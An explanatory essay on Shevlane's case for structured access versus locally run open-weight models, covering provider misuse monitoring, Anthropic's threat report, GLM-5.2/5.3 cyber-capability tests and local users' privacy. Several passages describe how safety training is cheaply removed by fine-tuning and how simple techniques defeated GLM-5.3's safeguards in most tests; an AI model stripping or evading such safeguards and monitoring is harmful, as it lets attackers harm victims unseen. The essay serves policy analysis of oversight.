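# Structured access and locally run open-weight models: the dispute over misuse oversight and privacy

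## Shevlane's argument for structured access

A company that has trained a large language model can publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone with enough hardware can then download the weights and run the model, a process called inference. Or the company can keep the weights on its own servers and offer an API (application programming interface), through which customers' software sends requests and receives answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. It reserves "open source" for releases that also include components such as the code and training data, under terms that let people use and change the model freely.

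Open weights allow local inference, in which the model runs on hardware the user controls and prompts and answers need never leave it. llama.cpp, a free software library that the programmer Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023, runs language models on ordinary computers. Ollama, an application built on llama.cpp, downloads and manages models. r/LocalLLaMA is a Reddit forum for people who run and adapt such models. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written on the forum between March 2023 and January 2025.

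Toby Shevlane (2022) made the case for API access in *Structured Access*, a chapter he wrote at the University of Oxford. He proposed that developers let people use an AI system through a controlled interaction, without giving them what they would need to modify or copy it. One of his reasons was that a developer who runs the model can watch how people use it and cut off those who break the rules. This arrangement also gives the developer the user's prompts, so his argument conflicts with the wish to keep prompts private by running models at home.

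### A model as information and as a tool

Shevlane starts from the dilemma that publishing a broadly capable model makes its harmful uses available to everyone along with its useful ones, while withholding it wastes the useful ones and prevents outside researchers from studying its safety. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his summary of the chapter for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, he noted that developers had not shared many of the previous year's most capable models at all.

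AI researchers were then debating "publication norms", meaning which research outputs to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane thinks this question is too narrow, because a file of weights is both information and a tool. People can inspect the file, copy it and pass it on. With a suitable computer, they can also use it to write the conclusion of an essay or sort social media posts by political category. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane compares this to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. He concedes in a note that the separation is imperfect. An alien who drove a car would learn something about how cars work, and a person who uses a model through a web page learns at least that its capabilities are achievable.

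With facts, it is often possible to share some information and hold back the dangerous part. A sniffer dog, for example, signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing anything else about the contents. Know-how is harder to divide, because the same knowledge serves both good and bad applications. Shevlane writes that there is "no sweet spot" where a user knows enough to achieve only the beneficial ends. The knowledge a user needs to run the software at all is enough to run it for any purpose.

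Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. They published the weights but withheld the generation code, which turns the model's probabilities into sentences, citing "occasional toxic outputs". Users therefore got no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot, toxic outputs included. Shevlane grants that people who take the trouble to find the code may be more responsible on average, but calls this a very imprecise and insecure way to control use. He also describes the outputs as "often" offensive, whereas Zhang and colleagues wrote "occasional". Zhang and colleagues also ran an invitation-only demonstration site with toxicity controls, which is much closer to what Shevlane recommends than the release he criticizes.

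OpenAI at first shared only the smaller versions of GPT-2, an earlier language model, because it believed they would write less convincing fake news. These versions were also worse at everything else, and nothing stopped users from modifying them. Shevlane counts this as selective disclosure, so it too falls outside his definition of structured access.

Disclosure has two more defects in Shevlane's account. A developer cannot take back what it has published, and recipients can pass it on to people the developer would never have chosen. Irreversibility is a serious problem because nobody predicts the effects of a technology well. In the summary, Shevlane connects it to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. Developers of open-weight models accept that release is irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk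 Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the nonprofit-style enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open-weight release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

### Use controls, and the controls that protect them

Shevlane uses the term "use controls" for limits on who may use a model, for what and how. A developer can build these controls into the software, for instance by training the model so that it never learns a dangerous capability or by filtering its outputs. The developer can also build them into the procedure for getting access. For example, to prevent customers from using a language model for medical diagnosis, a developer could turn away those who want it for that purpose rather than remove medical text from the training data.

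Shevlane illustrates structured access with DNA synthesis. Some laboratories print DNA sequences to order. Researchers need these sequences, but in theory someone could use them to make a bioweapon, so the laboratory has to screen each order before printing it. The customer receives the DNA without ever using the printer. As the printing technology spreads, there are also calls for manufacturers to build in locks that limit what the machines can print. These locks would be similar to controls on a model that runs on the user's own computer.

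Shevlane's main AI example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered from 2020 through an API and a web interface, partly for commercial reasons and partly from concern about mass-produced disinformation. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. Companies could build products on the model if OpenAI approved. Shevlane describes how a company might confine a chatbot to mathematics. Its software would place each user's question below a few sample questions and answers, including one in which the chatbot declines to answer a question about the 1996 US presidential election. OpenAI could see the prompts sent to its API, so it could in theory notice if the company later loosened this restriction.

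Shevlane's argument also calls for modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from removing the use controls by altering the model or rebuilding it. Shevlane imagines a developer who builds a system to a high standard of safety and then publishes all of it, including the training code and data. A user could retrain the model until it learns a capability that the developer left out. Another could edit the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, so that it no longer penalizes unsafe behavior, and then rerun the training from the start. Vetting users would also fail, since anyone who can rebuild the model can share it with people the developer would have refused.

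Later experiments support Shevlane's view of published weights but complicate his view of APIs. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite one that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. But Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites another in which ten adversarial examples compromised the safety training of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service (fine-tuning is further training on a small set of new data). Shevlane had hoped that APIs would let users modify models in this way without downloading them, with the developer vetting what users proposed. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke the customer's access, which nobody can do to a downloaded copy. Their reply is sound if the provider does examine what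 customers train on.

### Cloud and local deployment

Structured access does not strictly require a cloud service. Shevlane also considers what he calls local deployment, where the developer ships a locked copy that runs on the user's hardware, as in a phone or a car. Control by control, his comparison comes out like this:

| Control | Model on the developer's servers | Locked copy on the user's hardware |
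|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Users log in; the developer can refuse some and give others more access | The developer can choose recipients or demand a license key, with less security |
| Rules on use | The developer sets rules by purpose, enforces them and changes them over time | The software can enforce only what the developer built into it |
| Rate limits | The developer caps the number of queries per user | He names no equivalent |
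| Monitoring | The developer can watch use and block violators | The developer has no direct view |
| Revocation | The developer can cut off a user or withdraw a capability | A time-limited license can expire, if the lock holds |
| Protection from modification | The user has no copy to modify | Obfuscation or encryption of the weights, which a determined attacker may defeat |

Monitoring matters most for the dispute with local users. Shevlane writes that with a local copy there is "no way for the developer to directly monitor and police" its use. The word "directly" leaves open that the developer could learn of misuse in other ways, such as from a victim's report. In his summary, he says more bluntly that researchers who open-source a model commonly have no way of knowing how people are using it. He asserts that monitoring in the cloud enables enforcement, but offers no figures on how much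 misuse it catches. In a web forum discussion of *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, one reader objected that monitoring could take a lot of labor and that people with prohibited aims have every reason to hide them. Someone replied that they expected automation to handle the labor, but conceded that queries and outputs would not always give enough information.

Shevlane calls structured access on local hardware an "uphill struggle" because it is hard to control how people interact with software on their own computers. A filter that the developer adds as a separate module may be easy to remove. In 2022 he cited a small technical literature on stronger protections. One method trains a smaller, simpler model on the outputs of the original, which hides the original's structure and produces a model less suited to fine-tuning. Another adds weights that don't affect performance unless someone alters them,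 in which case performance changes drastically. A third makes the model work well only with a secret key, which the developer can store in trusted hardware. He wanted more such work for cases where the cloud is unavailable, such as a self-driving car that cannot count on an internet connection. Progress since then looks modest. Gomes reports a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes, and that current techniques against tampering remain insufficient.

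People who run open-weight models with llama.cpp or Ollama have the weights themselves, rather than a locked copy, and can alter them freely. In Shevlane's terms, their access has no structure, so none of the entries in the right-hand column that depend on a lock apply to them.

### The objection that this centralizes power

Under structured access, the developer is primarily responsible for operating the controls. Shevlane himself raises the criticism that developers, who sell AI services, may grant or refuse access for commercial reasons, and that it is unclear to whom they answer for these decisions. With GPT-3, OpenAI wrote its own rules, including a ban on targeted political advertising.

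Shevlane first answers that structured access can be part of a wider system of governance. Just as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, they could forbid developers to provide access that undermines AI regulation. Governments or independent civil society bodies could also set standards for who gets access to which capabilities. He also suggests a shared hosting platform, a "GitHub for structured access" (GitHub is a site where programmers publish code), whose expert staff would make access decisions for many developers. Toh and Jain go further and propose that regulating bodies assign each AI system to one of three tiers of access.

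He also disputes that publishing a model distributes power. He borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld between a freedom (nothing forbids me from doing something) and a power (I can change what others may do). A person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how anyone else uses it, and so no share in setting the common rules. Shevlane uses this distinction to identify two meanings of "democratizing" AI. It can mean that many people can use the technology, or that they can collectively influence how developers design and deploy it. He thinks the second is closer to the political meaning of the word, and open release can prevent it by leaving no point at which a collective decision would take effect.

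Shevlane's last reply is that many AI technologies, he suspects, will favor those who already have legal authority, data or money, even if the technologies are widely available. Making handcuffs widely available would not spread the power to make arrests, because the law gives police officers that power and handcuffs only help them use it. Similarly, an employee cannot simply turn a company's worker-surveillance system on the boss. Structured access might even restrain the powerful, for instance if developers denied their models to governments that wanted them for political repression. A recent case fits the analogy. OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run them on isolated classified systems without negotiating a usage policy.

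Where no outside governance exists, Shevlane's appeal to regulators does not hold, and the Hohfeldian distinction, though still correct, no longer supports his argument. He says himself that structured access gives the developer de facto power and that only a wider governance framework can distribute it. Without that framework, neither API users nor users of open weights have a vote on the rules, but users of open weights keep a freedom that API users have only conditionally. Someone worried about domination by a few companies could reasonably prefer open weights.

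The handcuffs analogy holds up better, because it concerns who benefits from a technology, regardless of who regulates it. Whether it is true varies from case to case. Researchers cited by Lee and colleagues argue that even the most open releases fail to democratize AI research and development, because the work still requires a data center's worth of computing. Gomes gives the main evidence on the other side, writing that countries that cannot train their own models can download smaller ones and adapt them to ordinary servers, and that restricting access without offering an alternative would deepen their dependence on foreign providers. Tse and colleagues also count the diffusion of power among the benefits of open weights. Without outside rules, denying models to repressive governments depends entirely on the developer's willingness to refuse a customer.

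### What he says about the user's privacy

A developer who can check prompts for misuse can ordinarily also read them. Shevlane addresses this in a single parenthesis, saying that monitoring can be done in a privacy-preserving way and citing *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). In his conclusion, however, he lists as an open question how to respect the privacy of users' activity while monitoring them for compliance. Together, the two passages amount to a claim that privacy-preserving monitoring is possible in principle.

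Trask and colleagues support that claim with a survey of cryptographic methods that let a computer process data it cannot read. Combined with methods for proving that a computation ran correctly, these would let an auditor run a targeted test, such as a search for patterns of fraud, and learn only the result. An API provider using them might learn that a conversation had triggered a misuse test while other conversations stayed private. The obstacles in 2020 were practical. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, needed heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute jointly on data that each keeps secret, needed a lot of network traffic. The field also lacked general-purpose software for either method.

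Trask and colleagues also describe a "copy problem", in which anyone who shares information loses technical control over what the recipient does with it. Shevlane makes the same argument about developers who publish model weights, but it applies equally to users who type their medical history into a model on somebody else's server. Appointing an overseer to guard against abuse exposes the data to one more party, which Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem. Their worked examples are research data, smart electricity meters and credit scores. Neither they nor Shevlane specifies a test that would identify harmful conversations with a language model while leaving the others unread.

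## What providers see of misuse, and what they lose when weights are released

Shevlane expected that a developer who runs the model could notice misuse, but he had no figures on how often this happens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publishes accounts of the misuse it finds. Since the summer of 2026, several organizations have also tested what attackers could do with open-weight models that nobody monitors.

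### One harmful request, on a server and at home

Suppose someone asks a model for help breaking into a company's mail server. If they use an API, the request arrives under an account, usually with an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to bill. The provider knows who is paying, or at least whose key the sender holds. Someone who runs the model at home needs no account to use it, though they may have left a trace on the site where they downloaded the weights.

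The provider's software can then screen the request and the answer, often with a smaller model trained to recognize harmful ones, and block the answer or flag the account. When the model runs on a user's own computer, the provider's only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A user can undo that training cheaply, as the Llama 2 experiment showed.

Many harmful requests look innocent on their own. An administrator and a thief might both ask for a list of a company's servers, so a provider that wants to tell them apart has to keep records of requests for a while and look for patterns. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, any record is on their own disk. The user can delete it, and the police would have to find the machine to read it.

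Once software has flagged an account, the provider's investigators can read its record, look for other accounts belonging to the same people, and judge whether the user is a criminal or a hired security tester. They can then ban the accounts and warn the police, the victim or other AI companies. Providers can do none of this when someone runs a model on their own computer. The first person to notice the misuse is then probably the victim, who may see what the attacker did to a mail server, for example, but not what the attacker asked the model.

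Some companies, though, host open-weight models on their own servers and sell access to them. These hosts can keep records and close accounts like any other API provider, but once the weights are released, attackers can choose a host that doesn't do this or run the model themselves.

### What Anthropic caught, and how late

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives detailed evidence that this kind of oversight can work. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs).

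In one case, a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organizations. They took student records from an education company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Anthropic banned their accounts and added monitoring for related activity. It also worked out that two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan province, and that one member was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. A victim's investigators would struggle to learn that from traces on their network. Anthropic presumably learned some of this from what the operators typed, so the case also suggests how much a provider can learn about any customer.

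In a more damaging case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to leak it, took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They also reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group and contacted authorities and victims, but one of the breaches had taken only hours from first access to bulk theft. Banning accounts after an investigation is too slow to prevent a theft like that, though it can still prevent later ones.

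The same attackers stole API keys from companies they broke into, and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. In a separate case, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. To the provider, such traffic appears to come from the key's legitimate owner, which is one reason criminals want the keys. Anthropic stresses that the thieves took the keys from customers and never breached its own systems. This makes little difference to oversight, because the first step, identifying who is making a request, had already failed.

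The report also doesn't show how much misuse goes undetected. Anthropic disrupted every operation it describes, but it could only describe operations it had noticed. It chose the most notable and novel cases, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse either. Apart from one distillation case, it found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. It says that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber tasks. That may have kept attackers away, but Anthropic would have found the same thing if attackers had used these models and hidden it well. Anthropic could estimate the share of misuse it misses by having testers run mock operations from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many it catches.

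### Logging as a deterrent

Records can also protect people without being read, by deterring attackers, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Until June 2026, he writes, an attacker could set up fake accounts and coax a closed model into helping, but the provider logged everything. If the provider later discovered the attacker, defenders would learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe calls this "the cost of hiding in a panopticon" and thinks it limited attackers' use of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

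On June 16 the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that can do such tasks. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put its agent abilities on a par with those of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at roughly half the running cost. Saxe expects that attackers can easily retrain it to comply with any request and run it privately on a single large server. He also expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

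If Saxe is right that logging deters attackers, Anthropic's threat report understates the value of oversight, because the attackers who were deterred never appear in it. But the report also describes aaffiliated case that counts against him, in which a group linked to Russian state espionage used Claude at every stage of its operations against more than twenty organizations, despite having plenty to lose from exposure. Saxe has no count of the attackers who held back. He infers deterrence from how slowly they took up AI agents, and there are other explanations for that. A commenter on his essay was surprised that attackers had not made more use of the earlier DeepSeek-V4 models, which the commenter already found very powerful. The commenter suggested that big models are hard to set up, while renting them from a host means being monitored. Attackers' avoidance of monitoring would support Saxe,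 but the difficulty of setup suggests that logging was only part of what held them back.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, wants to make closed models widely available "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response", so that many more defenders can use the best ones, even if some attackers can too. At the time, Anthropic was withholding its strongest hacking model, Mythos, from most defenders. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He also wants American companies to release more open weights, so he shares Shevlane's belief in monitoring but not the view that it requires keeping capable weights private. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies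 of the Five Eyes (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as a sign that they no longer think it possible to confine these capabilities to well-meaning users.

### What tests found about GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, the next model from China's Z.ai, followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and compared it with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish on its own. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's model produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

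Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. This result matters most for casual misusers, because a determined attacker with the weights can retrain the model and has little need to trick it.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and evidence that an open rival is dangerous makes Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos look wise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has no product to sell, though it is an American agency judging a Chinese company. Its assessment of September 17, which Fasano and colleagues quote, supports Anthropic on capability by ranking GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment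 of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the previous model's performance on safeguards "mixed". That verdict is milder than Anthropic's, but it concerns a different model.

The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and never completed the other ten. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

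Anthropic had also introduced a newer model, Mythos 5, since April. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding and confirming flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8%, but worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, and Mythos 5 completed 247.

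Several groups have estimated how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months before it. So in June the best open-weight model lagged less at hacking than in general. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the same model was 4 to 7 months behind on cyber, with the larger figure for long, multi-step attacks. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The latest cyber estimate is from Barry at the research group Epoch AI, whose *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their results do not show that the gap has widened again.

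The gap is roughly how long controls on a closed model keep an ability away from people who would misuse it, and defenders can use that time. Under Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, selected organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

### Whether serious attacks have followed

Researchers asked for evidence on this well before GLM-5.3. In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues responded to such caution in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked for estimates of marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people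 could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They found that research at the time was too thin to estimate this risk for most kinds of misuse.

Saxe's argument fits this framework well, although it concerns what providers can see more than what attackers can do. A thief with a stolen key could already use a capable model for three weeks. With GLM-5.2, the same thief gets a model that may be slightly weaker, but nobody records its use or can cut off access.

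Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks the marginal risk has turned out smaller than many people feared. In *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, which Blanco dates to October 6, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos seem dangerous. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Even if Mythos had leaked in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. He said those who warn about open weights had made a falsifiable prediction, that the current models would cripple digital infrastructure, and he expected it to fail.

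Later that month, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people named "Black October" was followed by news of a suspected large theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim. He largely stands by it but is "nervous", and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a costly, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but notes that an attacker would still have to get people to the page. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, since defenders who search for flaws to fix them also increase the number of disclosures.

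How much the lack of evidence means depends on which prediction it tests. If GLM-5.3 had let criminals shut down hospitals or power grids, everyone would know, even if no one had logged the prompts. For that prediction, the weeks without such attacks count in Lambert's favor, though there have not been many.

They count for much less if the prediction is a moderate rise in theft and espionage. Anthropic could tie particular break-ins to Claude because it had records of what the attackers did with it. When the model runs on the attacker's own machine, investigators see a break-in and may never learn which model helped, or whether one did. Blanco sums up the position in early October as "No serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3", but one would expect that whether or not the model had contributed to such a rise. Public reports of misuse can also lag by months, and Anthropic's September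 report includes operations it had disrupted as early as the previous December.

An attack on Taiwan shows how misuse can be discovered without a provider's records. ChinaTechNews.com's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that Dream, an Israeli AI firm, discovered the attack. Over four days in July, AI agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and took 2,500 personnel records. Experts suspect hackers from China, but neither Dream nor Taiwan would confirm this. The chairman of Taiwan's network information center believes it is the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry, however, described a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with agents such as OpenClaw. AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the ministry also said the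 agencies had "handled" the incident, which overstates their success if the attackers took 2,500 records.

This attack does not quite qualify as the serious open-weight attack that Lambert had not seen. Dream said that the hackers built their system from open-source agents, meaning software that breaks a task into steps and sends each step to a model. OpenClaw works with both closed and open-weight models, so its use does not settle whether a provider could have seen the requests. The attack also came before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. It is better evidence that agents can do real damage to a government than that open weights made the damage possible.

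### Managing weights that nobody can recall

More recent governance work mostly assumes that developers will keep releasing capable weights, and examines what anyone can still control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that open-weight models bring real benefits, especially to people with fewer resources, but warns that misuse outside monitored services is harder to prevent and trace. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still reduce the risk after developers have lost control, but only by applying export controls at the right chokepoints.

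Developers can instead act before release, as Z.ai tried to do with GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, an arrangement close to Shevlane's structured access. About a month after the weights came out, Anthropic published tests in which simple techniques still defeated the safeguards most of the time, but Z.ai could no longer withdraw the model.

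## Why people who run models locally cite privacy

Saxe worries that nobody records what an attacker types into a local model. Many people with no interest in hacking are drawn to local models partly because nobody records what they type either.

### A prompt's path through Ollama

Suppose a woman wants to ask a model about a medical symptom using Ollama on her laptop. Once she has downloaded the model's weights, the model needs no internet connection, as Kivimäki (2025) notes in *Usability Evaluation of the Local Large Language Models*.

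Her question goes to a server program that Ollama runs on the same laptop. By default, this program listens only at 127.0.0.1, an address that other computers cannot reach. It loads the weights into memory, adds markers for the start and end of the user's turn, and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that the model handles as numbers. The model then computes its answer one token at a time. The steps are much the same when llama.cpp runs without Ollama.

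Ollama tells users, "We don't see your prompts or data when you run locally." Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested this by running 205 Ollama sessions while watching for outgoing network traffic. They saw no attempt to contact an outside server and got the same result for LM Studio, a similar application.

### How large a model fits at home

The weights have to fit in the computer's memory. Developers commonly publish them as 16-bit numbers, and quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight in fewer bits, at some cost in precision. The sum is simple:

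memory in bytes = number of parameters (weights) × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 4 GB at 4 bits, so a good laptop can run the 4-bit version. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and needs about 372 GB even at 4 bits.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Ibrahim and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in a popular 4-bit format, and its file takes up 5.6 GB instead of 4.5 GB. The format stores some weights at higher precision, so the average is about five bits per weight. At that rate, GLM-5.2 would need about 465 GB. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation.

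*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, gives some idea of what people run. SentinelLABS and the internet-mapping company Censys scanned for Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of the formats they saw. These servers may not be typical of home computers, most of which scans can't reach.

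Someone who wants to run GLM-5.2 can buy a large server or rent one, but renting means sending prompts to another company's computer, which running a model locally is meant to avoid. The estimates that open-weight models are several months behind closed ones describe models that don't fit on a laptop, so they understate how much capability a privacy-minded home user gives up.

### What local users say they want

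Lee and colleagues found one r/LocalLLaMA member who liked not having to send code or personal data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data." Another member used language models in therapy and needed to keep patients' information private.

Members gave many other reasons. Unannounced changes to an API had broken one person's workflow. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest API. A third, however, estimated that Apple hardware would have to run at full load for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices. Some disliked refusals and compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut." They wanted uncensored models for uses including horror stories and erotic role-play.

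The evidence does not support a ranking of these motives, because Lee and colleagues drew them from 55 heavily discussed threads and did not count how many members held each view. The threads end in January 2025, and people who post on an enthusiasts' forum may differ from people who just install Ollama. There seems to be no representative survey of local users. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, lists local use, retraining and lower cost as reasons that researchers and businesses favor open models. It also quotes Elizabeth Seger's view that the clearest argument for them is preventing a concentration of power.

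*PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey by Zufferey and colleagues that asked 422 people, mostly in Europe, how often they shared ten kinds of personal data with chatbots. People who ran their own models reported sharing more in most categories. Perhaps they felt safer, or perhaps people with sensitive things to discuss are more likely to set up a local model. Either explanation suggests that privacy affects how local users behave, as well as the reasons they give for running models locally.

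A compromise with Shevlane that detected misuse without reading conversations might satisfy the therapist, but not the people who object to refusals, because they reject the use controls themselves. Forum members also saw little risk in letting people retrain models freely, arguing that bad actors will always exist. That argument is weak because a model could make those bad actors more effective.

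### What can happen to chats on a provider's servers

A provider's investigators can read conversations that its software has flagged, and a dishonest employee might read others. Running the model at home removes this risk because no provider staff are involved.

Training on chats is easier to avoid while still using a cloud service. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the company does not train on business customers' data by default and that consumers can choose in their settings whether their chats are used for training. Users still have to trust the company to honor that choice.

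A breach at an online AI service could expose many people's chats at once. In *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik warns that people paste in passwords, medical details and private thoughts, and that some smaller services have poor security or relay prompts through several other companies. A thief who wanted chats from people running models at home would have to break into their computers one by one.

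Providers can also change their policies after people come to rely on them. The weights on a laptop don't change, but the software that runs them may. On macOS and Windows, for example, Ollama downloads updates automatically and installs them when the user restarts it.

Governments can demand chats too. OpenAI publishes how many requests it receives in *Trust & transparency*. The latest figures, for January to June 2026, so far give only the number of requests, while those for the previous half-year also show how often the company handed over data.

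| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts affected | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content (name, email, payments) | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content (prompts, files, answers) | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

The table leaves out US national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to report only as a range, 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025. Content requests nearly doubled in the next half-year. These numbers are still tiny for a company with more than a billion weekly users, so an ordinary person's chats are very unlikely to be requested. The totals are less reassuring for someone a government is already looking for. OpenAI (2025) says it responds only to legal process consistent with international human rights norms, or in emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury, but users depend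 on the company to judge which requests qualify.

OpenAI also reports some activity without a government request. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but not to search for it. OpenAI searches voluntarily, and few people would want it to stop, but it can't search the conversations of someone who runs a model at home.

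### The order to keep deleted chats

A civil lawsuit affected many more people than any of these requests. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and on May 13, 2025, the court ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The programmer Simon Willison called this "very worrying" in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. The order covered even temporary chats, and API traffic that OpenAI normally kept for only 30 days.

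According to OpenAI, the court's preservation order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and to API customers without a zero data retention agreement. These users had no part in the lawsuit, but deleting a chat no longer removed it from OpenAI's systems.

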